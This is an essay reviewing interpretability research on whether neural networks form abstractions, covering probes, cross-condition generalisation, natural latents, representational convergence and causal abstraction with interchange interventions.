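*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) criticises interpretability researchers rather than the networks. It accuses them of reifying "internal representations", which means treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing. The paper's precedent is intelligence testing. According to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis to condense the correlations between many test scores into one component, then took that component for a real thing called intelligence. But the same method will extract a component from any set of variables, even unrelated ones such as oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

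A sparse autoencoder also returns a dictionary of features whatever activations it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found regions predicting social emotions in a dead salmon.

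Researchers can best answer the objection that a feature is only a name by intervening on the network. They can change one internal quantity, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes as predicted, which Spearman couldn't do with a person. Causal analyses can mislead too, so an intervention needs a comparison. The same analysis should fail on a random network, and the proposed label should predict the results better than explicit alternatives do. Passing these tests gives evidence that a feature is more than a name, which the inputs that activate it don't provide on their own.

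Even a real cause can be mislabeled, and *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* extends this worry to the variables in causal tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what individual neurons, the units inside a network's layers, add to its output. One neuron in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. The neuron is part of the network, not a statistical construction, but its label still depended on whether people looked at when it activates or at what it adds to the output. It seems to abstract a word that completes different facts, not a person.

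### Are networks made of discrete features?

Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised a related doubt in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepted that networks represent many features as directions in their activations, but doubted that they represent all or nearly all features this way and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network.

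In one of Smith's examples, a network might represent three colours and three shapes by combining six directions, one for each colour and each shape. A sparse autoencoder with too much capacity could instead learn nine features, one for every combination. These would miss the structure that lets the network recombine colours with shapes, though they might look more precise. With four attributes of ten values each, the gap grows to 40 directions if the network combines them and 10,000 if every combination has its own. Smith compares a system that lists every combination to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

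His deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without containing any state that stands for the rule about knights. The knowledge may instead lie in many small circuits that together produce legal moves, and Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Smith adds that some states serve a function but have no counterpart in the input, such as a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Such a state makes sense only to someone who understands its procedure.

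Recent evidence supports discrete features more than Smith expected. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if networks have basic features, larger dictionaries should find the common ones again and add rarer ones. They tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. As predicted, larger dictionaries kept many of the features of smaller ones, and dictionaries trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries also recovered both broad features and their narrower subtypes, which eases the worry about whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the real feature.

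Other researchers think a network's own neurons are already its natural units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that these neurons are mostly legible. He reports that the last layer of an older image network had seemed almost impossible to interpret, but ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of its neurons easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

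These results undermine the claim that networks are hopelessly tangled, but they differ on what the basic units are, and none rules out tacit knowledge. A stable dictionary might also reflect patterns in the data that the network never uses as units.

Abstraction doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. A group of directions or a whole circuit could meet the four conditions as well as a single feature could. For example, a tacit rule for knights could ignore irrelevant details of the position, work on new boards and control the program's moves. Recombination would be harder to establish because there would be no single state to move into a new context. Researchers would have to transplant the circuit's result instead.

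### From the verdict of 2021 to the assessment of 2026

In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) concluded that no AI system of the time was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. An image classifier could label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", but people also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and bridging a gender gap. They can imagine using one leg to make a bridge from a sofa to a coffee table. For Mitchell, abstracting a concept means extending it by analogy to new situations like these, so she judged abstraction mainly by how widely a concept can be extended.

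A year later, Shanahan and Mitchell divided abstraction into three operations: seeing a similarity, forming a concept of the similar things, and applying it to infer something new. They thought nobody yet knew how to build these into agents that learn by trial and reward. In one comparison, children aged six to ten and agents from a 2019 competition had to push a box into a tall pillar to get a reward down from it. Forty-two per cent of the children and none of the agents succeeded. Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledged that the children had years of experience with real objects, while the agents had known only a sparse virtual arena. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in transfer came from the way the agents learned.

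Both verdicts predate today's language models. A current chatbot can readily explain what a bridge loan has in common with a footbridge, but this is only weak evidence of reach because people have written so much about such metaphors. Mitchell's more recent essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, focuses instead on how systems excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at related tasks. This unevenness suggests that the systems have some abstractions but that their reach is patchy.

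Millière and Buckner reach a similarly mixed conclusion. They reject the argument that a language model can't reason because it only predicts the next word, which they call the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what it does, just as "maximising offspring" doesn't describe how a bird navigates. They also warn against relying on high scores alone, since models that solved advanced mathematics problems had trouble with whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But people are also more accurate when the content of a logical problem fits what they already believe, so sensitivity to content doesn't by itself show that a system lacks the rule.

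They find strong evidence that language models represent grammatical structure and use it. The case for reasoning is tenuous if reasoning requires a thinker who takes the premises to justify the conclusion. But if it requires only general procedures that work on structured representations, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that transformers can meet the requirement in principle. Some of the clearest mechanisms, however, come from transformers trained on small formal tasks rather than on ordinary text.

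## Measuring abstraction in a network's activity

A probe may classify colour perfectly from a network's activations and still have learned one cue for red squares and an unrelated one for red circles. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed a stricter test. They designed it for neurons in monkeys, but it works just as well on artificial networks. The researcher trains the probe under some conditions, such as squares only, and tests it under others, such as circles only. If the probe still distinguishes red from blue, the activity represents colour in what they call an abstract format. The probe's accuracy on the new conditions is its cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Chance is 50 per cent when there are two possible values.

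### Four shapes, two arrangements

Suppose a layer has three units, and consider two ways in which it might respond to four inputs:

| Input | Tangled arrangement | Flat arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

In both arrangements, the third number is 0 for red and 1 for blue, so a probe trained on all four inputs classifies colour perfectly.

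Now train the probe on the squares alone. A standard method picks the maximum-margin boundary, the flat surface that stays as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. With only two examples, this surface cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. In the tangled arrangement the line runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and the boundary consists of the points where

first number + third number = 1.

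The red circle gives 1 + 0 = 1 and the blue circle gives 0 + 1 = 1. Both lie exactly on the boundary, so the probe does no better than chance on them. In the flat arrangement, the probe learns the boundary "third number = ½" from the squares, and this boundary classifies both circles correctly.

The first unit makes the probe unreliable on circles. Among squares, this unit predicts colour as well as the third unit does, so the probe gives the two equal weight. But the first unit indicates the wrong colour when the shape is a circle.

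The parallelism score measures the same thing more directly. It is the cosine of the angle between the step from red to blue among squares and the step from red to blue among circles, which is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for steps at right angles. In the tangled arrangement the steps are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), so the cosine is 0. In the flat one both steps are (0, 0, 1), so the cosine is 1. Points can be paired across the two colours in more than one way, and Bernardi and colleagues use the pairing that gives the highest score. For CCGP they instead average over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions. This is stricter, and even the flat arrangement gets less than a perfect score, because a red square and a blue circle differ in both colour and shape, and training on only those two doesn't determine which one the probe should learn.

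The tangled arrangement has the advantage that a flat boundary can divide its four points into any two pairs. It can even group red squares with blue circles, which no flat boundary can do in the flat arrangement. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity shattering dimensionality and define it as a linear probe's average accuracy over all even splits of the conditions. A system with a high value can easily learn arbitrary new responses, and it can still be abstract. For example, if the first unit's response shrinks from 1 to ½, a probe trained on squares gets both circles right, the parallelism score is 0.6, and every split is still possible as long as noise doesn't blur the points together.

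Two of the geometries that pass the test resemble Locke's and Berkeley's accounts of general ideas. In one, all the red inputs collapse to nearly the same point and information about shape is lost, as Locke's account requires. In the flat arrangement, shape can still be read but doesn't affect the reading of colour, which is closer to Berkeley's account. Bernardi and colleagues found that the difference matters in practice, because a search for clusters alone would have missed one of their variables in two of the three brain regions they examined.

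### Monkeys, digits and nonsense words

Their two monkeys looked at one of four images and either released a button or kept holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct responses and rewards changed for all four images at once. After discovering the change on one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They had apparently inferred which of two contexts they were in, although nothing on the screen showed it.

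The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Three two-valued variables (context, response and reward) give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary probes could read most of these divisions, but only a few had a CCGP above chance. Context was one of those few in all three regions just before a new image took effect. After the image appeared, a probe could still read context from one prefrontal region with about 90 per cent accuracy, but CCGP for context there was at chance, so the region then represented context in a format like the tangled arrangement.

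Bernardi and colleagues also report that CCGP for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, but that ordinary decoding accuracy was not significantly lower. In the two prefrontal regions, however, both measures fell by similar amounts (about 0.07 for CCGP and 0.05 to 0.06 for decoding), and the decoding estimates were much noisier. The comparison is therefore fairly weak evidence that the monkeys erred because they lost the abstract format rather than the information about context.

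The same team trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Probes could read all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four from its last hidden layer almost perfectly. Only the odd/even and large/small splits had a CCGP significantly above chance. CCGP therefore identified the variables that the network was trained to report, which ordinary probing could not do.

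*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turns the monkeys' task into text. A model is given a nonsense word such as "baf" or "zir", answers left or right, and is told its reward. All the correct answers reverse at unannounced points. A model that relearns each word separately will then get each one wrong once, but a model that infers the reversal can get the second word right after missing the first. Zeng and Wang sorted sessions by whether accuracy on that second word beat chance, then compared the internal states of open-weight Llama and Qwen models between the two groups. When they trained the probe for context on one pair of words and tested it on another, CCGP averaged 0.850 in the sessions with inference and 0.754 in the others. Word identity was equally decodable in both groups, at about 0.99, so the difference was specific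 to context.

Another result suggests that high CCGP is not a reliable sign of successful reasoning. In the sessions without inference, CCGP for context was already near 0.90 just before a new word arrived. The models had a general representation of context but still failed to answer according to it on the trials that tested inference.

Zeng and Wang also trained models to make the geometry more regular, by making the steps between conditions more parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training objective used the experimenters' labels for the hidden context, so it may have taught the models about the task as well as rearranging what they already represented.

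### Why many tasks flatten the geometry

The digit network acquired its two abstract variables because it had to report them. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked whether a network would also come to represent variables it did not have to report. They began with five continuous variables, which can be thought of as properties of a fruit, such as size, colour and ripeness. A first network scrambled these into a sparse code that spread them over nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4 per cent of units responding to any one input. This code kept all the information, but probes trained on one half of the input range did badly on the other half.

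A second network received the scrambled code and learned one or more yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a random flat boundary, so the answer depended on a weighted mixture of all five. Johnston and Fusi then trained a probe to perform new tasks from the activity of the layer before the output, using half of the space for training and the other half for testing. They trained ten networks for each number of tasks. With one task, the layer retained little information except the answer to that task. With eight, the probe's accuracy in the test half passed 90 per cent. With nine, r² passed 0.8 (1 would be perfect) on a stricter test, in which a probe had to recover a variable's value, not just which side of a boundary it fell on, even though no task had supplied those values.

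Their explanation is about dimensions. In a simplified version of the network, the loss for an input x is

L(x) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(aᵢ · x) − wᵢ · r(x)]²,

where aᵢ sets the boundary for task i, r(x) is the activity of the layer, and wᵢ is the set of weights that reads the answer from it. Twenty tasks have twenty answers, but all twenty depend on the same five numbers and are therefore correlated. The answers vary along roughly min(P, D) dimensions, where P is the number of tasks and D the number of variables. Gradient descent strengthens a component of the activity with the same number of dimensions. Once there are more tasks than variables, a layer that lays out the five variables in straight lines can serve every task at once.

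The explanation predicts that networks will not form an abstract representation when their tasks have nothing in common, and Johnston and Fusi confirmed this. They divided the space into a grid of chambers and created each task by randomly assigning every chamber to "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop an abstract representation of the five variables, but networks also trained on 15 ordinary tasks did, even with more than 45 grid tasks. The geometry seems to depend on whether enough of the tasks share a structure, and adding many unrelated tasks does little harm.

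Johnston and Fusi found similar results with images. They passed pictures of chairs and simple shapes through a network already trained to recognise objects. That network's representations of position, size and rotation were not abstract by these measures, but a few added layers, trained on many tasks, produced representations that were. On types of chair not used to train the added layers, probes for broad categories still transferred well, but probes for exact values did less well. With the simple shapes, both kinds of probe transferred.

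In all these experiments, the researchers chose the variables and built the tasks from them. A language model is trained without such a list, but Johnston and Fusi suggest that predicting the consequences of one's actions may amount to doing many tasks at once. The same might be true of predicting text. They also distinguish the abstract representations they study from abstract operations, such as holding an item in memory across a delay. Other researchers have found that networks reuse such operations from task to task. A network could have abstract representations without abstract operations, or the reverse.

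### Breadth of data as well as depth

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Absolute abstraction* that a network needs a broad range of data as well as depth to form abstract representations. Depth is the usual explanation of abstraction, since early layers respond to edges, later ones respond to objects, and each step discards some detail. Orientale Caputo and colleagues borrow the renormalisation group from physics, a procedure that repeatedly blurs a system's fine detail and rescales what is left. In their version, rescaling means taking in a wider domain.

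Imagine a naturalist who describes animals with a fixed number of yes-or-no features, ordered from the broadest to the finest, and who then learns of a new continent. The naturalist adds a broad feature to cover the new variety, moves the others down one place, and drops the finest to make room. A further adjustment keeps the average length of a description the same, by treating more animals as typical ones that need no features. Orientale Caputo and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to a single distribution of descriptions, whatever the starting point. It is closely related to one called the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a description s is

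h(s) = e^(−g·m(s)) / Z.

Here m(s) is the position of the finest feature present, g sets how quickly finer descriptions become rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally detailed descriptions are equally likely, whatever they describe.

The team then measured how far real networks were from this distribution as the training data grew from handwritten 2s to all digits, then letters and pictures of clothing. In autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, the compressed code moved closer to the distribution as depth or the breadth of the data increased. But in deep belief networks, another type of network, the code at a fixed depth moved closer as the data broadened and later moved away again. The team takes this as a sign that broader data requires greater depth.

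The argument for breadth is plausible and fits Johnston and Fusi's finding about the number of tasks. But the distance from the model is a strange measure of abstraction, because it depends only on how often each code occurs. If someone randomly shuffled the codes among the images, so that a 7 received the code of a shoe, the score would not change. A low distance therefore can't show that the network has grouped the right things together. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that they characterise representations without reference to what they represent.

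### Summaries that separate distant things

The measures so far start from a network, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the world. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away, and that a small summary captures what does. For example, a gas in a cylinder contains a vast number of moving molecules, but predicting how it will push a piston requires little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. He also proposes that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries, and that human concepts are largely made up of them.

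Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. Divide what can be observed into parts X₁, X₂, … Xₙ, for instance well-separated regions of a gas that has settled down. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, … Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to work out Λ.

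Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Given the temperature, the molecules in one region give no information about those in another, and a thermometer in any region gives the same reading. A variable can also meet one condition without the other. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, but neither batch determines it exactly. The side that came up more often is usually the same in both batches, so it is nearly redundant, but even when it is known, one batch still gives much information about the other.

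The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts but may explain them with different hidden variables. Any variable that mediates must contain everything the parts have in common, because the parts are related only through it. A redundant variable is something the parts have in common, so if Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob can calculate it from whatever mediating variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be calculable from Bob's only if it is redundant, meaning it can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

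This result is stronger than it may look, because philosophers have long worried that two theories could agree on every prediction and have nothing else in common. But it applies only where a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell stress that there may be none. A rule that people readily grasp can fail to be natural in this sense. In the grid puzzle from the beginning, the rule "the largest shape turns green" mediates between the example pairs, provided that the puzzle's author drew the grids independently. But the rule isn't redundant, because the pair with the yellow zigzag fits "yellow shapes turn green" just as well. Large batches of pairs would make it nearly redundant, but a puzzle supplies only two or three pairs.

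Critics of the wider hypothesis point to how much human concepts vary. Traditional Pacific navigators tracked the bearing of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and anthropologists used to maps drawn from above had great trouble understanding this method. The concept of a tree may depend mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably also depends on human instincts and history. Also, when even the best summary is too large for a mind to hold, what the mind should drop depends on what it cares about. Wentworth replies that needs and values affect which abstractions a mind picks up, but not which ones are available, and that the available ones are distinct enough for two people who both have a concept of snow to mean the same thing by it. That seems right for gases and perhaps for trees, but for other concepts it is a conjecture. The theorem doesn't settle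 it, because it assumes that the two agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe.

### Do different networks converge?

If natural abstractions exist, separately trained networks should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. They treat images and texts as projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and argue that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as the models grow and train on more varied data and tasks.

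One way to test this is to give a set of images to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then compare which items each represents as similar. A simple score, mutual nearest neighbours, measures how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, as a share of the ten. Other scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

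Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can appear more alike when they are not. First, when a layer has many units compared with the number of items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated random numbers. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for this, they shuffle the texts so that the texts no longer match the images, repeat the entire analysis many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

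Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with their texts. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods (which things are close to which) and not on a common global layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

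*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses distances or only which items are linked. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on amounts of similarity. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items together, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction, this score also rose with the models' capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the rise flattened for both neighbours and trees. So as the networks become more capable, they become more alike in which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much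 less so in how far apart those items are.

Unlike the previous two results, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) deals directly with parallel steps, by comparing the direction of the step from one item to another across models. In its simulations, these directions matched less closely across models when the underlying concepts were no longer parallel from model to model, or when broad and narrow concepts within one model were no longer at right angles.

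Why networks converge is less clear. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including that training is biased towards simple solutions and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second reason is close to Johnston and Fusi's explanation, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) explicitly connects the two. Networks may also converge simply because they learned from similar data with similar objectives, which Gröger and colleagues consider compatible with their results.

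*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. A network that tracks size and one that tracks colour number could arrange a set of grids in the same way and get a high similarity score, unless the grids vary the two properties independently.

### Geometry without use

CCGP is the best guide to the first two of the four conditions for a genuine abstraction. A high score means that a probe can still read one variable when others change, and that it can do so for combinations that were not in the probe's training data. However, the network itself may have seen those combinations many times in training, unless the researcher also held them out, as Johnston and Fusi did with some of their chairs and shapes. The natural latents framework specifies what a good summary of the world would leave out, but a researcher still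 has to find a natural latent in the network's activations. Agreement between networks is at best indirect evidence for either of the first two conditions.

Parallel steps also make some recombination possible. If the step from small to large is the same for every shape, adding it to the representation of a new shape should give a larger version of that shape. Johnston and Fusi tried this in a network that could also redraw its inputs. They worked out the step for size from two shapes, added it to the representation of a third, and produced pictures of the third shape at different sizes.

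The scores don't distinguish visual, procedural and epistemic abstraction. A probe for colour, a visual variable, might reach a CCGP of 0.9, and so might a probe for context in the nonsense-word task. But the context probe could be detecting either that the model has switched to a second set of responses, which is procedural, or that it represents the rules as having changed, which is epistemic because it is a claim about the model's situation. The eight conditions could occupy the same eight points in activity space in both cases, so the scores would be the same.

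None of these scores shows that the network uses the structure being measured. An engineer could add three units to a network, give them the flat arrangement, and set all their outgoing weights to zero. A probe trained on squares would transfer perfectly to circles, even though the units would have no effect on the rest of the network. A network can also use an abstraction that the probe misses. In the tangled arrangement, a later layer that takes only the third number responds to colour in the same way for squares and circles, although a probe trained on squares does no better than chance on circles. Only an intervention can show which numbers the later layers depend on.

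## Testing whether a network uses an abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose a probe on one of the network's layers reads off a + b without error. The network may have computed a + b as a step towards the answer. But it may instead add all three numbers at once and keep a + b in a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Or the layer may hold a and b in separate units, and the probe adds them by giving each a weight of 1. The probe gets a perfect score in all three cases.

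To find out whether the network uses a + b, a researcher has to change the part of the layer that seems to hold this sum and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The prediction comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system.

### An algorithm, a map and a swap

The theory needs a high-level algorithm and an alignment map. The supposed algorithm for the adding network has two steps:

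S = a + b

output = S + c

The alignment map pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable. For example, it might pair S with a group of units in the second layer.

The standard experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), whose correct answers are 6 and 15. The researcher then reruns the base input, but replaces the group's activation with the one it had on the source input and computes the later layers as usual. If the group functions as S, the network now has 4 + 5 = 9 where it had 1 + 2 = 3. It still has 3 for c, so it should output 9 + 3 = 12. We wouldn't expect a network that had only memorised its answers to output 12, because 12 is the wrong answer to both sums.

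There are two ways to arrive at that prediction. We can change the network and then translate its new state into the algorithm's terms, or we can translate first and then change the algorithm, by setting S to 9. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both ways give the same result for every permitted intervention i:

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Here τ translates the network's state and ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, so the network must give the same answers as the algorithm when neither is changed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other techniques in the same terms, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering a model by adding to its activations.

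A single output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by six. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

| What the group holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
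| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

### Learning the alignment and scoring it

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's) ÷ (pairs tested).

They can rarely find a variable by picking out units, because trained networks tend to spread each variable over many of them. Suppose a layer has two units, which hold

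u₁ = 3S + 4c and u₂ = 4S − 3c,

and the next layer outputs (7u₁ + u₂)/25, which always equals S + c. The activation is (21, 3) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (51, 18) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Copying u₁ across gives an output of 14.4, and copying u₂ gives 6.6. But S does have a direction of its own in this layer, r = (0.6, 0.8), and the researcher can swap along that direction only:

new activation = base + r × (r · source − r · base).

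The two products are 45 and 15, so the swap adds 30 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation. The result is (39, 27), and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such directions automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to rotate the candidate directions until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. A variable may need several directions at right angles. The researcher usually chooses how many, although a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number.

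Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They then searched each layer for the three numbers (a, b and c), the sum of each pair, and the complete sum. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In between, a + b scored higher than a + c or b + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to a but not c when it processes b. Even a + b was only partly accurate, so the network seems to have had no single stage at which it had added two numbers but not yet the third.

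The complete sum had a perfect IIA in every layer, even those where the network had not yet added anything, because copying a, b and c across separately changes the answer in the same way as copying their total. A perfect score therefore shows that the swapped part carries enough information to determine the variable, but the network may not have computed the variable yet.

A middling score is ambiguous in another way, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out, because it doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fails on. An IIA of 80 per cent could mean that the algorithm's failures are scattered across the inputs, or that it describes the network perfectly on most inputs and not at all on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different algorithms for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained, which makes the description more accurate but means it covers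 fewer of them.

### Why a causal match suggests a representation

Since we can observe only numbers affecting other numbers, philosophers ask what justifies saying that the network computes with a representation of a + b. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argue that a system carries out a computation if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, once we redescribe the system's state in suitable variables. The rotation above is one such redescription.

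Meaning then comes from causal role. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the algorithm compares the relations within two pairs of items. When the second pair is two faces, an intermediate variable is 1 if they have the same expression and 0 if they don't. If the inputs already stand for particular faces and the output for yes or no, this variable carries information about sameness, which the next step uses. The variable can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets it to 0, the answer is wrong in the way we would expect from someone who had mistaken the expressions. Geiger, Harding and Icard require that a representation carry information, that the information be used, and that error be possible. A part of a network that plays the same causal role inherits the same content.

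Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the frog's "fly or bee" problem arises again. A network that treats one pair of different faces as the same may be misrepresenting them, or it may be correctly running an algorithm that includes that exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with the exception. They think the algorithm without it can still be the better explanation, because it is simpler or because the larger system corrects the odd answer. Researchers still have to judge when to prefer a simple, slightly inaccurate algorithm to a complicated, exact one.

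The argument also takes for granted what the inputs and outputs stand for. This is reasonable for an adding network, whose designers decide what its inputs stand for, but more contentious for a chatbot.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Everything so far depends on which alignment maps we allow. A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. They assume that each input leaves a distinct activation in every layer, that for each possible output every layer has an activation that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Language models seem to nearly meet these conditions.

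The proof depends on the map being unrestricted. If no two inputs share an activation, the activations identify exactly which inputs went into a swap. The map can then send each combination to an activation from which the network happens to give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the algorithm describes, and the network contributes little more than distinct activations.

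Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues applied a flexible map, itself a neural network, to a small network with random weights. They reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on the hierarchical equality task, where guessing would be right about half the time. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one. The largest model they used began to get these sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before the first step. A flexible map also gave a perfect match for untrained versions of two smaller models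 that never learned the task.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But they fall short of it for a third hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first item into memory and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed at around 50 per cent with every map the team tried. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find it.

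Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow any map, a match is not evidence that the network uses the abstraction. If they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they assume that networks store variables along straight directions, and will miss any that a network stores differently. Researchers have found such variables in some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks use the size of an activation to record an item's position and the activation's direction to record which item it is.

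Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They think even a contorted map gives a real kind of control, because it describes exactly how to alter the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would. They say that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense, but deny that every such implementation is explanatory. That seems right, though if implementation is this easy to achieve, it can't settle whether a network has an abstraction.

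### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that other methods, like interventions, can succeed on a network with no relevant mechanism. For example, maps of which pixels influenced an image classifier can still look sensible after its weights are randomised, and searches for circuits have found them in random networks.

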